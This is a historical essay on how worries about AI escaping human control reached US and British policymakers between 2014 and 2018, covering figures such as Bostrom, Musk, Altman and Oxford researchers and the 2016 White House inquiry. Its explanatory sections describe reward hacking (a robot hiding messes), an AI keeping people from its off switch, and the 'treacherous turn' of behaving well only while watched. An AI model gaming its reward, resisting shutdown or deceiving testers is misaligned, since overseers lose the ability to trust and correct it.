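# How AI Risk First Reached Government Policymakers, 2014–2018

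## What AI risk meant in 2014 and how its route into government can be traced

Between 2014 and 2018, officials in Washington and London began to take evidence on the idea that artificial intelligence might one day become capable enough to escape human control, with catastrophic results. Until then, the idea had circulated mostly in a few research institutes and books. "AI risk" here means only that danger, and not nearer-term concerns such as biased decisions, lost jobs and lost privacy, which have their own experts. Philosophers, mathematicians, staff of small charities and a handful of celebrities brought AI risk to government. It is not obvious which of them officials listened to, or whether what officials heard changed anything.

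### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as translating text or recommending films. Accounts from this period treat general AI, or AGI, as something that does not yet exist. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written in the last months of the Obama administration, defined AGI as a notional system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price submitted to a UK parliamentary committee in April 2016, described superintelligence as general AI that greatly exceeds human capacities.

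The idea of an "intelligence explosion" links the second step to the third. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, people can set it to design its successor, which can then design a better one, and so on until machines are far ahead of people. The National Science and Technology Council set out this argument but added in a footnote that such growth might be unlikely or even impossible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. As Price told the committee, the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, had already written about an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965. Good expected it to have an enormous effect on the world but could not tell whether that effect would be good or bad.

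### A goal that is not quite the right one

A more capable machine can be more dangerous even if nothing malfunctions and nobody gives it a malicious order. Suppose an engineer wants a robot that keeps a house clean. Nobody knows how to write "a clean house" into software, so the engineer awards the robot one point each time a mess disappears from its camera's view. Scrubbing a spill takes ten minutes and dragging a rug over it takes ten seconds, but both earn one point. In an hour with enough spills, the robot can earn 6 points by scrubbing or 360 by using the rug. If the house runs out of spills, the robot can make another by knocking over a plant. Training that pushes the score up will therefore push the robot towards hiding messes instead of cleaning them.

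With a clumsy robot this is a nuisance, because the owner can lift the rug, see the problem and change the rule. But a robot that is switched off scores no points, so a system able to plan ahead would score higher by keeping people away from the switch. A system much more capable than its owner might succeed.

The robot that covers up messes was a stock example by 2016. That autumn, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley compiled a selection of letters to the White House, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. In one letter, Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, used the robot to explain "reward hacking", which means earning the reward without doing the job. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, listed the problem of the switch among four research topics he considered ready for funding. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI, worried that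 systems would pursue their programmed goals "all too well", and wanted to dispel the Hollywood idea of a machine that wakes up and rebels.

In another of the letters that MIRI selected, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that it is harder than it sounds for the engineer to write a better rule, because people rely on shared, unspoken knowledge when they talk about what they value. Any formal list will leave out things too obvious to mention. He compared the result to the story of Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for.

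Sceptics disputed little of this. In a letter to the White House on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, Stephen Smith wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but conceded that it was still unclear how to embed moral values in machines. The main disagreement was over how powerful such systems would become, and how soon.

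### Why "decades away" sounded reasonable

AI had made surprising progress over the previous few years. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the best program's error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind in London, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game far harder for computers than chess.

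Both were narrow successes. AlphaGo could play Go but could not describe a photograph. Researchers could make pictures that looked like random static to people but that an image program would confidently label as a particular object. The National Science and Technology Council judged that decades of attempts to reach general AI by broadening narrow systems had made little progress. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of industry experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The council also noted that earlier predictions had been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

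But "decades" covered a wide range of estimates. In a footnote, the same officials put expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. Their report also cited a survey, in a passage that MIRI highlighted, in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040, then twenty-four years away. When a leading AI researcher said "decades away" to reassure people, Price read it as a reason to start work. Officials and campaigners could thus agree on the rough date and still disagree about what to do, since a minister facing an election within five years would not treat a date twenty-four years away as a deadline.

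### Five small organisations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the worry. Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Since 2012 it has studied dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, worked on the theory of keeping advanced AI under control. In March 2014, Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that brought scientists together with donors and celebrities. The Global Priorities Project was a tiny policy group that FHI ran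 jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford.

Rationalists try to reason better about uncertain questions. Many of them met online, and they took up AI risk early. Effective altruists try to find out which ways of doing good achieve the most and then act on the answer. Both communities overlap with universities. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its long-serving researchers, recalls that FHI helped start the blog from which LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, later grew. He also places the origins of effective altruism in Oxford, in the work of William MacAskill and of Toby Ord, an FHI researcher.

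### Three kinds of standing

Officials cannot hear everyone, and they choose partly by who a person is. Academic credentials are the standing that comes from a university post, a degree or published research. A community-trained person came to the subject through rationalist or effective altruist organisations. A public figure gets a hearing on AI because of fame won elsewhere, as Elon Musk did through cars and rockets and Stephen Hawking through cosmology. The test in each case is whether the same person would have been heard without the university post, if those organisations had never existed, or without the fame.

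A researcher can check which title officials printed beside a person's name, who paid that person's salary, and who made the introduction, but cannot test how 2016 would have gone otherwise.

Owen Cotton-Barratt is a useful test case because his affiliations overlapped. According to the short biography *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, on an effective altruist website, he took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Oxford, became a research fellow at FHI, and had also been director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Katja Grace's *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (2014) lists him as that project's lead researcher. When he gave evidence to Parliament in May 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) gave only his FHI title, although the Global Priorities Project was one of the four bodies behind the accompanying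 written submission.

The mathematician probably needed both his Oxford post and the effective altruist organisations. Without the post, he would have come before the committee as a witness from an obscure charity, and it is hard to see why a pure mathematician would have been working on AI policy without the organisations. The official record lists only the Oxford post, so anyone who counts witnesses by their printed titles will overstate what academic credentials did on their own.

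Fame also played a part in Owen Cotton-Barratt's career. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a profile for FLI, wrote that he received a $119,670 grant to study priorities in AI safety, from a programme funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. A famous person can also be heard without attending. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, quoted Musk's phrase about "summoning the demon" in her first question, although he was not a witness.

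### Access, mention and adoption

Access, the easiest kind of success, means that an official met the person, read the submission or called the witness. Mention means that the idea then appears in an official document, whether or not the officials who wrote it agree. Adoption means that someone with the power to take up a recommendation does so.

Price's submission shows how much access, mention and adoption differ. He asked the Commons committee to propose a standing body, under the government's chief scientific adviser, to monitor the long-term future of AI. He had access once the committee had accepted and published his paper. A reference to his idea in the committee's report would be a mention. If the committee made the proposal itself, that would be a weak form of adoption, because a select committee, a group of members of Parliament who investigate a subject, can only recommend that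 the government create the body.

Dates help distinguish the stages. The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page lists the committee's report under 12 October 2016 and the government's response under 16 January 2017. Anyone who claims that evidence changed policy should be able to point to something in the government's response or in what ministers did afterwards.

Adoption can also come late. In *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*, a question-and-answer session with effective altruists held before the British election of May 2015, Sebastian Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt said they were aiming at policy in 5 to 15 years rather than 1 to 3. On that schedule, 2018 would be too early to stop counting and conclude that the effort had failed.

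### The records and their gaps

Public documents are the firmest evidence. Witness lists show who appeared and under what title. Written submissions record what people asked for, but they prove little about standing when anyone could submit, as with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which drew 161 responses. A footnote shows that an official, or an official's assistant, had come across a paper. Government replies are the best guide to adoption because ministers have to accept or decline recommendations in writing, although they may "accept" something they were already doing.

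Much of the activity left no such trace. In March 2014 Cotton-Barratt told Grace that the Global Priorities Project had some access to "moderately senior" people in government and the civil service, and that somebody had asked for a stack of copies of its draft report on new technological risks to hand round the office. Grace's notes do not name the person or the department. A year later Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt said that decision-makers had begun to approach them privately for advice. That may well be true, but they were also trying to raise £100,000 by the end of May from readers who would want to hear it.

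The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* omits all policy advice to governments because there had been so much of it and it was unclear which occasions mattered.

Institutions have the same motive as individuals. The Oxford Martin School (2016), of which FHI was then part, announced that its academics had contributed to the Commons report, and mentioned FHI's proposal for regulatory bodies. Sending evidence counts as access, and the announcement doesn't show anything more. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a statement of CSER's achievements, claims a "significant effect" on British and international policy. Two of its examples are a new parliamentary group and a campaign for a bill, but members of Parliament can form a group, and people can campaign for a bill, without any change in law or government policy.

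Memoirs need similar care. Sandberg warned that his history would be biased and incomplete. He named eight FHI staff whom the UK Parliament had invited to speak, but did not say when or on what subject. One of them, Michael Osborne, was best known for estimating how many jobs computers might take over, so the list cannot serve as a count of hearings on AI risk. Sworn court testimony can reveal a private meeting years later, but a witness who is a party to the case has a side to argue. A participant's story is good evidence when it matches a diary, a witness list or a published reply. An uncorroborated story may establish that a conversation took place, but it is poor evidence of what the official did next.

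## Famous warnings and first academic briefings, 2014–2015

In 2014 and 2015, Hawking, Musk and other famous people warned the public about AI risk, and a few of them tried to persuade politicians in private. Over the same period, researchers at Oxford wrote papers for officials and met with them. They usually wrote about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and treated AI as one example alongside engineered diseases and nuclear war.

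### Hawking's article and Bostrom's book

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent*, a British newspaper, published an article by Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard university textbook on AI. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek had won a Nobel prize. A Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer had just opened, and the four warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. They added that if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just tell them to call when they got here, but that people were treating AI in roughly that way.

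The four men asked nothing of governments on this point. They mentioned a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, a separate, nearer-term subject, and otherwise invited everyone to think about how to improve the odds. They also complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research outside a few small non-profit institutes, and they named FHI, CSER, MIRI and FLI. The warning came from FLI's network, although newspaper readers saw it as Hawking's. Tegmark was one of FLI's founders, and Hawking, Russell and Wilczek were its scientific advisers.

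Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that July and supplied the long argument that the article lacked. Bostrom began by arguing that a machine's aims cannot be inferred from its intelligence, so a superintelligence could in principle devote itself to making paperclips. He then extended the problem of the off switch, arguing that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and resist correction. His third step is the most awkward for a regulator, because it implies that good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence of how a machine would act once nobody could stop it. While the machine was still weak, it would do best by behaving well, since its owners would shut it down if it misbehaved. Bostrom called the later switch to bad behaviour the "treacherous turn".

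Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt someone. They wrote rules for aircraft, for example, after investigating crashes. If Bostrom was right, this approach would fail for superintelligence, because humanity might not recover from the first serious accident, so someone would have to work out how to control it beforehand. His chapters on strategy discussed the order in which technologies should arrive and whether rival projects should collaborate, but he did not propose a bill or an agency.

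Academic books of this kind normally reach a few thousand specialists, but on 2 August 2014 Musk recommended this one on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, a *New York Times* account of the quarrel that followed, Metz (2018) judged that the book had an outsized effect on the discussion of AI, one that some people would call fearmongering.

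### Musk's warnings and the open letter

Musk learned to worry about AI from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, rather than from Bostrom, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk. The two met in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk thought about this in silence for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

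Musk first tried to address the danger privately. He argued with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, but did not persuade him. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member, but it met only once and Musk thought it worthless. Musk then began holding dinners on AI safety.

In October 2014, answering a question about AI at a symposium at MIT, Musk called it probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He compared its developers to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure that he can control it, and newspapers around the world repeated the comparison. He also made a request to governments that probably drew less attention. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, but did not say what regulators should inspect or forbid.

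People who built AI systems were often unconvinced by these warnings. On 19 November 2014, as Metz reports, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to dinner in Palo Alto with two of the company's leading AI researchers, who tried to talk him out of his fears. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, recalled that Musk would not change his mind. A few weeks later Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, still argued in 2018 that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Among AI scientists, he said, it was "very much a fringe argument" that people should already worry about superintelligence.

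Etzioni's point about who agreed with Musk mattered to officials, who would ask the engineers first. It is weaker as an argument about the danger, since people who build a technology can misjudge where it is going. Two weeks before Google DeepMind revealed in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten a professional at Go, LeCun said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. His error was about the speed of progress, and a researcher who made it could still be right about Musk.

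FLI tried to win the engineers' support with an open letter in January 2015. The letter followed a private conference in Puerto Rico, and its early signatories included Hawking, Musk, Russell and Bostrom, as well as Hassabis, LeCun and other leading AI researchers. LeCun could sign it two months after his dinner with Musk because it was so mild and contained no prediction of catastrophe. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they would do what people wanted, and attached a list of topics that ran from legal liability for self-driving cars to the control of superintelligent machines.

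They made no demand of any government. FLI's second open letter, in July that year, did call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but an official could agree to that without holding any view about superintelligence.

A few days after the January letter, Musk gave FLI $10 million to pay for the research, through the sort of programme that a public research council might have run. Applicants submitted proposals, and in July FLI announced grants to 37 teams. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, a short post for FLI, reported that Bill Gates shared Musk's safety concerns, could not understand why others dismissed them, and had called the programme "absolutely fantastic".

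### Musk's meeting with Obama

If Musk's account is right, the public campaign also reached President Barack Obama. In April 2023 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-to-one meeting with Obama as president "not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation". Mollman (2023) quoted the post in a *Fortune* report, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*, and added that Obama had dined with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015.

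Musk told the story again under oath three years later, in a federal court in Oakland (Fortune, 2026). He was suing OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded in 2015, for abandoning its mission as a non-profit. "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," he said of Obama, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI* reported that he also told jurors he had "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI instead of asking for favours for his company.

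The February dinner and the one-to-one meeting were probably separate occasions. Isaacson dates the meeting to May 2015, and Mollman mentions the dinner without identifying it as the meeting. But Isaacson gives no source for the month, and Musk's memory for dates and figures from this period is poor. According to Isaacson, Page accused Musk of bias towards his own species in a well-known argument at a birthday party in 2013, but Kastle FM reports that Musk told the jury the argument happened in 2015. Musk also said in another post from 2023 that he had given OpenAI about $100 million, but Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for *The Verge*, reported that he put the figure at $38 million under questioning.

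According to Axios, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Lopatto and Robertson heard him ask for press reports or White House statements, and neither they nor Axios mention Musk offering any. Savitt was paid to challenge the story, and press releases seldom describe private talks with a president. Still, these accounts include no confirmation from anyone but Musk that the meeting was about AI safety. Obama mentioned Musk when he talked publicly about AI in 2016, but that doesn't show what the two men had discussed a year earlier.

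In Musk's favour, he made the claim in 2023, before he filed the lawsuit in 2024, so he did not invent it for the jury, although he was already attacking OpenAI in public by then. He also told Isaacson that the meeting had failed, because Obama "got it" but was not going to act on it. Admitting this can look like candour, but it also helps Musk by explaining why he had to found a laboratory himself when the government would not step in.

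The trial did not settle what Musk and Obama discussed in 2015, because the case was about OpenAI's obligations. An advisory jury found for OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. It seems likely that Musk met Obama alone that year and that AI came up, but Musk is the only source for the length of the discussion, the request for regulation and Obama's reaction.

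### Altman's proposals and a letter to the government

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the most detailed request of the public campaign. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post at the start of March, he wrote that the US and all other governments should regulate its development.

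Altman wanted regulators to look for groups around the world that seemed to be training such a system. He also wanted companies to show officials periodically what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Past some threshold of ability, the state might require developers to use computers with no outside connection, get a person's approval for each round of a system's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Groups that complied would receive generous public funding. These proposals were specific enough that a civil servant could have started work on them, but Altman did not say where the threshold lay or how anyone would measure it.

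He signed the posts alone, as an investor with a popular blog. At the end of the second, he thanked the people who had read drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism. As with Cotton-Barratt's Oxford title, the byline only partly shows who had shaped the argument.

Altman also wanted to send the government an open letter. Musk later said that Altman approached him about it in early March 2015 and that they began to sound out possible signatories. If so, the letter was already under way when Musk saw Obama. Isaacson's version, in which Musk turned to Altman after the president had disappointed him, oversimplifies the sequence.

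On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later released in the OpenAI litigation, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI that would comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

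A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory. He wrote that the "regulation letter" should wait until the laboratory was going, when he could release it with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and expected more people to support the letter once it was out. "Agree on all," Musk answered. Within about four months, a request for government action had become part of the launch of a private laboratory.

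The letter was probably never published. Musk's lawyers in the lawsuit said it was published on 28 October 2015. FLI's website gives the same date for the open letter of January 2015, which was about research and made no request of the American government, so the lawyers may have confused the two. OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Its founders promised to develop AI as a non-profit, for the benefit of humanity as a whole.

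### A chapter for the chief scientific adviser

The Oxford researchers had meanwhile got their argument into a British government publication. Each year the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the most senior scientist in the civil service, issued a themed report. Mark Walport, who held the post, chose innovation and risk for 2014. He published *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It* in November, with a volume of evidence and case studies by outside experts. Ord and Nick Beckstead, another philosopher at FHI, wrote a chapter in that volume, "Managing existential risk from emerging technologies" (pages 115 to 120, according to the *Research* page of Ord's website).

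The chapter was written to fit Walport's theme. It conceded that new technologies had usually done far more good than harm, but argued that the possible exceptions were unprecedented risks that might threaten large parts of the world or human survival. A reader in Whitehall could accept that without having an opinion on whether machines would one day think. The title mentioned "emerging technologies" rather than AI, so the chapter was easy to group with more familiar worries about biotechnology.

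Ord's Oxford post clearly helped, but his publications suggest another reason officials might have trusted him. By 2014 he had written for the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, on getting more health from each dollar of aid, and had contributed to a World Health Organization report on fair access to health care. Effective altruism had developed around cost-effectiveness in global health. Through his work on that subject, Ord had learned to write for people who allocate budgets, and he could apply that skill to a much stranger topic.

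His page also lists *Unprecedented technological risks*, which FHI issued in 2014. This was probably the finished version of the draft that, according to Cotton-Barratt, someone in government had wanted to pass around the office. The paper's existence makes his account more believable but doesn't show which office it was.

The same difficulty affects the early briefings at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British government departments, and at the prime minister's office. The evidence for them is what the Oxford groups have said about their own work. Such briefings are fairly common, and a group with a chapter in Walport's volume could plausibly have obtained them. But without a date, an official's name or minutes of the discussion, these accounts show at most that some conversations took place, not how much of the time was spent on AI.

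Anyone can check the six-page chapter, which is a large advantage over an hour with a president, even if the chapter seems minor by comparison. It shows that Walport's office thought two philosophers of existential risk were worth publishing, but not that the government agreed with them. Outside experts wrote the chapters, and ministers had no duty to respond.

### The United Nations and the Finnish foreign ministry

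On 14 October 2015, Tegmark and Bostrom spoke about AI to diplomats at the United Nations headquarters in New York. Georgia's mission to the UN and the UN's research institute on crime and justice held the meeting, much of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. AI was again a new addition to a list of dangers that the audience already dealt with. Countries could send representatives to listen, but a side meeting like this cannot pass resolutions.

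The firmest government support for the Oxford approach came from Finland. The Finnish foreign ministry paid the Global Priorities Project to study what diplomats could do about existential risk, and hosted a workshop in Helsinki. In the resulting report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, Farquhar, Halstead, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2017) thanked the ministry for its money and for advice that had improved the work "immeasurably". Funding and officials' time are a larger commitment than a meeting, which makes this a stronger form of access than anything else the researchers could document from these years.

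The argument they put to diplomats relied little on predictions about AI. A danger that is improbable in any one year can still matter, because the risk accumulates. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year becomes a chance of nearly 10 per cent over a century. Governments will nevertheless spend too little on prevention. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people that paid for a safeguard alone would receive only about 1 per cent of the benefit, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born and so cannot vote.

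Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues cited two cases in which governments had considered future generations. When assessing the storage of nuclear waste, governments had looked up to a million years ahead. Under the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, almost every country restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although much of the benefit would go to later generations.

They gave AI about half a page in their overview of dangers. They cited a survey of experts on when human-level AI might arrive, but warned that the sample was small and possibly biased. They said a superintelligence might make other dangers worse, for example by upsetting the balance of power between states, or might cause grave harm by itself if nobody had solved the problem of controlling it.

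Three workshops produced more than 100 proposals, and the team chose three with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers: rules for research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for an engineered pandemic, and more attention to existential risk in general. None of the three was specific to AI. The team weighed how much good each proposal would do and how easy it would be to make progress, and the second test probably counted against AI. A pandemic exercise could build on the World Health Organization, but the researchers acknowledged that few existing tools of government applied to machine superintelligence and that nobody knew what new ones should look like.

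The Oxford researchers had made AI respectable enough to discuss in a foreign ministry by presenting it as one existential risk among several. But this also meant that diplomats weighed it against dangers they already had institutions to handle, and they gave those dangers priority.

### Where the two efforts stood at the end of 2015

Musk had apparently spoken to President Obama once about AI, but he had no official role in AI policy and no staff in Washington to follow up on it. The Oxford researchers had dealt with a wider range of people, including civil servants, a chief scientific adviser and diplomats. These officials had far less power than Obama, but they could invite the researchers back, and the Finnish ministry did much more than that.

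The academics had more success than the famous figures in getting the risk mentioned in government publications. They had a chapter in one, although they had written it themselves and it was about existential risk in general. By the end of 2015, neither group could point to a stronger mention, a passage in which officials described the worry about AI in their own words. The famous warnings had appeared in newspapers and on Twitter, where officials could read them without having to reply.

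No government had set up the oversight that Musk wanted or the inspections that Altman had described, and Altman had put his own energy into OpenAI. The academics had asked for less, mainly research and attention, and it is hard to judge whether governments had met the request for attention.

The public campaign had instead attracted private money and shifted opinion. Allan Dafoe, who directed research on AI governance at FHI, told Metz in 2018 that one could now discuss the risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Hawking and Musk probably did more to make that possible than any briefing paper, although AlphaGo must have helped too. Some of Musk's money also went, through FLI's grants, to people writing the briefing papers, including Cotton-Barratt.

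## The White House asks for advice on AI, May to September 2016

On 3 May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced an inquiry into AI. It planned public workshops and set up a subcommittee to coordinate federal work on it. People who worried about AI risk, and people who thought they were wrong, could now write to OSTP without needing a sympathetic civil servant or a private meeting with the president.

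### Five workshops and an open call

The new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence belonged to the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Department of Labor, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, along with seven offices of the president's staff. According to the council, members were to follow progress in AI at home and abroad, watch for important milestones and advise on research priorities. AI risk groups could welcome the watch for milestones, since somebody would have to notice if general AI was getting close.

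OSTP planned four workshops and ended up holding five, each with outside partners.

| Date (2016) | City | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
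| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council; New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The hosts included the AAAI, a scholarly society that would soon tell the same officials that it doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but none of the AI risk organisations.

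The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a set of questions for the public, in the government's official journal on 27 June. "Safety and control issues" was third on the list of eleven topics, which also included law, jobs, training data and prizes for inventors. Anyone could reply in up to 2,000 words by web form, fax or post until 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials in charge, released the 161 responses on 6 September.

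Fewer than 161 people wrote, because one man sent at least three entries and a student's message appears twice. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published responses ranging from long corporate letters to single sentences. A truck driver feared for his job, and somebody recommended "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Another citizen asked whether officials had seen *Terminator* and imagined a machine that understood people could turn it off and did not want them to. Bostrom raised much the same problem in his letter, but he cited a technical paper on it and named experts who could advise the government on funding such research.

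### The officials in charge

Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, led the work. He was a Princeton computer scientist known for his work in computer security, and he had been the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. He co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology who had worked for many years on handwriting and fingerprint recognition software. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser and recent Harvard graduate, was the subcommittee's executive secretary and the contact for the request for information.

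None of the three had an evident connection with the rationalist or effective altruist communities. Felten and Garris came from branches of computing where "safety" and "security" are practical matters, such as whether an attacker can break into a program or how often a scanner mistakes one person for another. They were well prepared for warnings about machines that fail, but probably less so for the concern that a machine might succeed at the wrong thing.

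### Superintelligence at the Pittsburgh workshop

Pittsburgh was the obvious place to raise AI risk, but none of the 17 people on the programme for the public workshop there on 28 June came from FHI, CSER, MIRI or FLI. Spice (2016) had promised 17 technical experts in the university's announcement, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*. The workshop was the second day of a two-day event, and the only day that OSTP co-sponsored, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). The university ran the first day, an "exploratory technical workshop", with its own security research group. Felten spoke on both days, but Richard Mallah of FLI, the only speaker from an AI risk organisation, appeared on the first.

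An attendee who took long-term risk seriously wrote a detailed account of the talks. It mainly records what bore on that risk, so it makes the subject look more prominent than it was. According to this account, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the first to mention superintelligence, to some amusement in the audience. He pointed out that some people had come because of it. He said scientists would have to respond to the public's fears and also to the experts who shared them. He did not say whether he thought the fears were reasonable.

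Mallah argued directly that even a slight error in a machine's values, along a single dimension, could lead to a very bad outcome, because the quantities a learning system adjusts do not correspond neatly to the things people care about. He added that a machine exploring the world might also discover facts about itself, which could lead to reward hacking or a loss of control. Nobody asked him about his talk in the panel that followed.

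Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, offered a version that engineers found easier to accept. He had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents that learning systems might cause, such as a robot hiding messes instead of cleaning them. Amodei told the workshop that the public paid too much attention to general AI. He regarded the long-term dangers as extreme cases of ordinary accidents and thought it was too early to work on them directly. He thought people worried about those dangers should start by making current systems safe. The attendee thought that the paper resembled much of MIRI's work in different language, and that mainstream researchers had received it far better. Those researchers could support Amodei's work while believing that MIRI was wrong about the future.

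Several other speakers were more worried about public fear than about AI itself. Andrew Moore, head of Carnegie Mellon's school of computer science, warned that a few accidents could frighten people into halting a technology that might save many lives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops in Europe, where a public backlash had largely kept farmers from growing them. On a panel about what government should do, nobody was willing to say that it should regulate the design of AI systems.

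The attendee had expected a divided debate, and was surprised that almost nobody took long-term risk seriously. He suspected that newspaper articles quoting Musk and Hawking had made the researchers more dismissive. This was one person's impression after talking to about a dozen people. The celebrities had apparently helped make everyone in the room aware of superintelligence, but they may also have made it harder for experts to admit to worrying about it.

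### Jason Matheny, a former FHI associate in government

One speaker on the public day, Jason Matheny, had a connection with FHI. He directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds ambitious research for the American intelligence agencies. He told the workshop that AI systems needed verification, validation, security and control. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it does what its user needs. He also wanted benchmarks for measuring progress in AI, and invited the audience to send him research proposals, including small ones.

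Matheny visited the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as IARPA's director and discussed AI safety, biosecurity and policy on existential risk with its researchers. In a notice about the visit, FHI wrote that he had been a research associate there from 2009 to 2010 and that it had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". Bostrom also told OSTP that his group had informally advised IARPA in the past year. Both statements about the advice come from FHI, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and neither covers what IARPA did with the advice.

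Two years before his FHI appointment, Matheny published *Reducing the risk of human extinction* (2007) in a journal of risk analysis. He argued that preventing even a very improbable extinction could be worth a great deal, because it would protect all the people who might live later. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth against large asteroids. The Oxford researchers would later present similar reasoning to Finnish diplomats.

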